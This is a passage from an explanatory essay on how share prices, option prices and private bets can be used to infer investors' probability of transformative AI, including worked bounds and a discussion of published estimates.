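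Shen had predicted that this type of risk was the most likely to matter, which makes the result more credible. The explanation is less certain because it relies on a reading of the articles behind the peaks, and news of a new law can also raise fears of stricter rules. The pattern appeared before ChatGPT, when far fewer articles discussed AI risks, so the series may partly reflect general uncertainty about government policy.

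The study can't show whether investors worry about AI going catastrophically wrong, because the articles produced no usable series for the type of risk that includes it, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". Even a good series might reveal little, since a disaster that ruined every company would give investors no reason to prefer one share to another.

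## What probability of transformative AI prices can support

To estimate the probability that AI will transform the economy, an analyst has to treat a price as a weighted average of scenarios and work out how much weight investors put on transformation, because none of the prices or returns discussed so far gives that probability directly.

### Two beliefs behind one price

Suppose some investors are certain that a share is worth 100, while others see a 1% chance that it is worth 5,000 and a 99% chance that it is worth about 50.5. Ignoring discounting and attitudes to risk, both groups would pay the same price:

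0.01 × 5,000 + 0.99 × 50.5 ≈ 100

The two groups would disagree about a call with a strike of 1,000, which is worth nothing to the first group and 40 to the second (1% of 4,000). Options can distinguish the two beliefs only if exchanges list high enough strikes.

In mid-2024 a participant in an online forum said that OpenAI's high valuation could fit two different forecasts. The company might be almost certain to make a profit and have almost no chance of building human-level AI soon, or it might be likely to disappoint but have a one-in-a-thousand chance of building it. OpenAI had no traded options, so someone replied using Nvidia instead, and made the 10% estimate from the $275 and $280 calls described earlier.

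The size of the valuation limits how small the probability can be. If a one-in-a-thousand chance of success accounted for half of OpenAI's recent $1.25 trillion valuation, success would have to make the company worth $625 trillion in today's money, about 20 times the yearly output of the US. With a 5% chance, success would have to make it worth $12.5 trillion.

### Why a boom is not the same as a transformation

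Even with a perfect estimate of the odds that Nvidia's share price doubles, inferring the odds of transformative AI would require several further premises, each of which could be false.

An option pays only if transformative AI arrives, or investors come to expect it, before the option expires. Someone who sees a 30% chance of transformative AI, spread evenly over the next 15 years, sees only a 4% chance in the next two.

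Listed companies also have to capture enough of the gains, which is doubtful for the reasons given earlier. A commenter on *My simple AGI investment and insurance strategy*, a 2024 forum post about buying long-dated calls, replied that broad indexes add new companies as they go public. That helps only partly, because index investors miss any rise in a company's value before it joins the index.

The gains must then be large enough to lift the price past the strike. In Wachter and Wachter's most extreme scenario, AI adds 58% to US output by 2030. If the S&P 500 rose by 58% from its level of 7,297 on 4 December 2026, it would reach about 11,500, and a call with a strike of 12,000 would still pay nothing. Profits might grow faster or more slowly than output.

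Other causes can also produce a boom, so a call could pay a lot without transformative AI. Inflation raises share prices in dollars, and investors can become more optimistic. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes how optimism could have lasting effects even if valuations later fall. High valuations encourage companies to build AI capital, which shifts income towards owners who save much of it. Their saving lowers interest rates, which can sustain the larger stock of capital.

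Finally, buyers have to expect that they will be paid, and in money that still buys something. A commenter on *Tail SP 500 Call Options* pointed out that the Options Clearing Corporation guarantees listed options and had apparently never failed to honour one. Another doubted that society would still respect returns on investment after superintelligence arrives, and nobody could collect a payoff after human extinction. If the buyers in the example above saw a 50% chance that their winnings would be worthless, they would pay 20 for the call instead of 40, and an analyst would infer a probability of 0.5% when the buyers believed it was 1%.

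### Solving for the probability

Let T mean that transformative AI arrives, or that investors come to expect it, before an option expires. A boom can happen with or without T, so

P(boom) = P(T) × P(boom given T) + P(not T) × P(boom given not T)

Solving for P(T) gives

P(T) = [P(boom) − P(boom given not T)] / [P(boom given T) − P(boom given not T)]

Option prices supply only P(boom). The analyst has to assume the other two probabilities.

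For example, the higher of the two earlier estimates gave a 5% risk-neutral chance that the S&P 500 would end 2028 above 12,000. The table shows the value of P(T) implied if investors' actual probability is also 5%.

| Chance of a boom without T | If T brings a boom 90% of the time | 50% of the time | 20% of the time | 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 6.3% | 17% | 38% |
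| 4% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 6.3% | 17% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the same P(boom), the inferred probability of transformative AI ranges from zero to 50%. It is low if the analyst thinks transformation would usually enrich listed companies, and can be high if the analyst thinks it would usually enrich somebody else.

Anyone who can't estimate the chance of an ordinary boom can still calculate an upper bound. The last term of the identity can't be negative, so

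P(T) ≤ P(boom) / P(boom given T)

If T would bring a boom half the time, its probability is at most 10%. The bound rises to 100% if T would bring a boom only 5% of the time, in which case the option price does not limit the probability of T.

A lower bound above zero requires confidence that ordinary causes are too rare to explain the whole 5%. Few analysts could defend that confidence, because raising the probability of ordinary causes from 4% to 5% in the table reduces the probability of T to zero. In most cases, then, the price gives only an upper bound.

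Investors' attitudes to risk widen the range further. If a dollar is worth three times as much to them in a boom, a risk-neutral probability of 5% corresponds to a real-world probability of 1.7%, and the bound of 10% falls to 3.4%. If a dollar is worth half as much, the real-world probability is 9.5% and the bound rises to 19%.

Mixing the two kinds of probability can produce a negative P(T). In early 2025, options implied a 1.8% chance that the S&P 500 would roughly double in four years, while the historical figure was 4.3%. If the chance of a doubling is 4.3% without T and 50% with it, an overall chance of 1.8% gives a P(T) of −5.5%. Either investors thought a doubling without T was less likely than it had been in the past, or the 1.8% understated the odds they saw.

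Nvidia's calls are even harder to interpret because its shares can double without any wider transformation. In mid-2024 the implied chance of doubling was 11%. If T would double the shares half the time, P(T) is 22% if no ordinary boom could double them, but 2.5% if there was a 10% chance of a boom doubling them without T. The lower figure is more believable because the shares came close to the strike in October 2026 without a transformation.

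### Published estimates

Wachter and Wachter offer the most explicit estimate from share prices. In May 2026 the S&P 500 had a dividend yield of 1.06%. They assumed that investors require a return of about 8% a year after inflation, based on a 2.7% yield on 30-year TIPS and a 5% risk premium. The constant-growth formula then implies that dividends will grow by about 7% a year after inflation.

They attributed all of this growth to AI booms, each of which multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7, a gain of 169%. If p is the yearly chance of a boom after 2030,

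p × 169% = 7%, so p ≈ 4%

At that rate, the chance of at least one boom in 20 years is 56%. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the calculation at a time.

| Assumption | Yearly chance of a boom |
|---|---|
| As published | 4% |
| Investors require 6% | 3% |
| Ordinary growth and share buybacks each explain 2 points of the 7% | 1.8% |
| AI companies pay only a third of all dividends | 12% |
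| A boom doubles productivity, as Amazon's spending implies | 7% |
| A boom multiplies productivity by 6.1, as Oracle's spending implies | 1.4% |

Buybacks matter because they raise dividends per share without raising the total cash that companies produce. AI's share of dividends also matters, because a boom in a small sector barely raises the whole index. The published equation in effect treats AI as nearly the entire market, which it isn't yet but might become after several booms.

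The 4% is also not a probability of transformative AI. The boom that Wachter and Wachter think has already begun adds only about 5% to GDP by itself. They give a 50% probability to a "transformative" scenario that adds 20% by 2030, and 25% to a "singularity" that adds 58%. But these probabilities follow from assuming a 50% chance of another boom in each of two years, which they chose to represent maximum uncertainty and did not derive from share prices.

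*Hedging the Singularity* calculates prices from assumed probabilities, rather than the reverse. It finds that with a 0.5% yearly chance of a singularity, AI shares would cost 1.4 times as much per dollar of dividends as other shares, and with a 1% chance they would cost twice as much. The paper calls these ratios "broadly suggestive" of actual prices. An analyst who measured a ratio of 1.5 could infer a chance of about 0.6% a year, or 6% over ten years, but only by accepting the paper's assumption that a singularity would make households a quarter poorer. If it made them 50% richer, even a 1% yearly chance would give a ratio of only 1.04.

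Writers on online forums have tried simpler arguments. *My simple AGI investment and insurance strategy* concluded from Nasdaq futures that investors either put the chance of a gradual AI takeoff before 2030 below 1%, or thought it very unlikely to bring much growth, or both. Low prices limit only the product of P(T) and P(boom given T), so either or both could be low. The post favoured another explanation, that traders had hardly considered the question.

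An older essay, *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?*, looked at the 2016 match in which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Alphabet's shares rose by about 4% during the match, and the Nasdaq rose by 2%. The essay set out the argument that such a small difference means investors confidently rejected the idea that superintelligence would arrive soon.

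The inference depends on how much superintelligence would have raised Alphabet's value. If it would have made the shares ten times as valuable, an extra 2% corresponds to a rise in its probability of only about 0.2 percentage points. If it would have made them 50% more valuable, the rise is 4 percentage points. Both figures are changes in the probability, not its level. A 2% difference could also easily be due to chance.

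A private bet avoids most of these difficulties. In August 2026 five people bet on whether US GDP per person, after inflation, will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on fast growth against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other, odds that imply a 20% probability.

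The bet requires no assumption about which companies profit, and the stakes rise with inflation. But the 20% is only a price that five people agreed on. If they ignored risk, one side thought the chance was higher than 20% and the other thought it was lower. Payment also depends on their honour, since nobody set the money aside. The terms are still a useful model for a contract that many people could trade, because they define the economic outcome directly.

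### An ordinary technology, or an insensitive price?

Today's prices may reflect an expectation that AI will be very profitable but won't change the economy's basic pace of growth. The valuations that OpenAI and Anthropic reached in spring 2026 don't require AI to transform the economy. Peterson imagines the world spending $5 trillion a year on AI software and services in 2036. To justify their valuations, the two companies would need 15% of that spending under his easier financial assumptions and 56% under his harder ones. The second share is demanding, but one successful industry could in principle supply that much revenue.

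The economist Basil Halperin, one of the three who argued against using share prices to forecast AI, also expects less than a transformation. In Roytburg (2026), *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, he predicts five years like "the dot-com boom, but twice as fast and twice as hard". His rule of thumb is that each extra point of economic growth adds about a point to real interest rates, so growth of 10% would push them to around 10%. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, which he attributes partly to data-centre spending, but they are still far below 10%.

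The other reading is that share prices are too insensitive to rule out a transformation. If investors see a 5% chance of an outcome that would triple the S&P 500, that adds about 10% to the index, which is too little for any valuation model to detect. A one-point rise in the probability would add about 2%, less than half of what the index gained on the day Huang returned to Nvidia.

Share prices were just as hard to interpret after Huang claimed in September 2026 that human-level AI had arrived with OpenAI's Astra model. On the next trading day, Nvidia's shares fell by 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which depends heavily on OpenAI, rose by 15%. Investors may have disbelieved Huang, already expected the model, or cared mainly about which developer was ahead. Bond yields give some support to the second explanation, since Andrews and Farboodi think yield movements around model releases suggest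 that investors "may take seriously" the possibility of transformative effects.

Both readings are reasonable, but given these prices, investors probably don't believe that transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and, if it arrives, a 50% chance of lifting the S&P 500 to 14,000. If they did, the call with a strike of 12,000 would be worth about $270, or about $100 if a dollar were worth only a third as much to them in the boom, compared with the earlier estimates of $17 and $72. Investors could still think transformative AI is likely in the 2030s, or likely sooner but of little benefit to the companies in the index.
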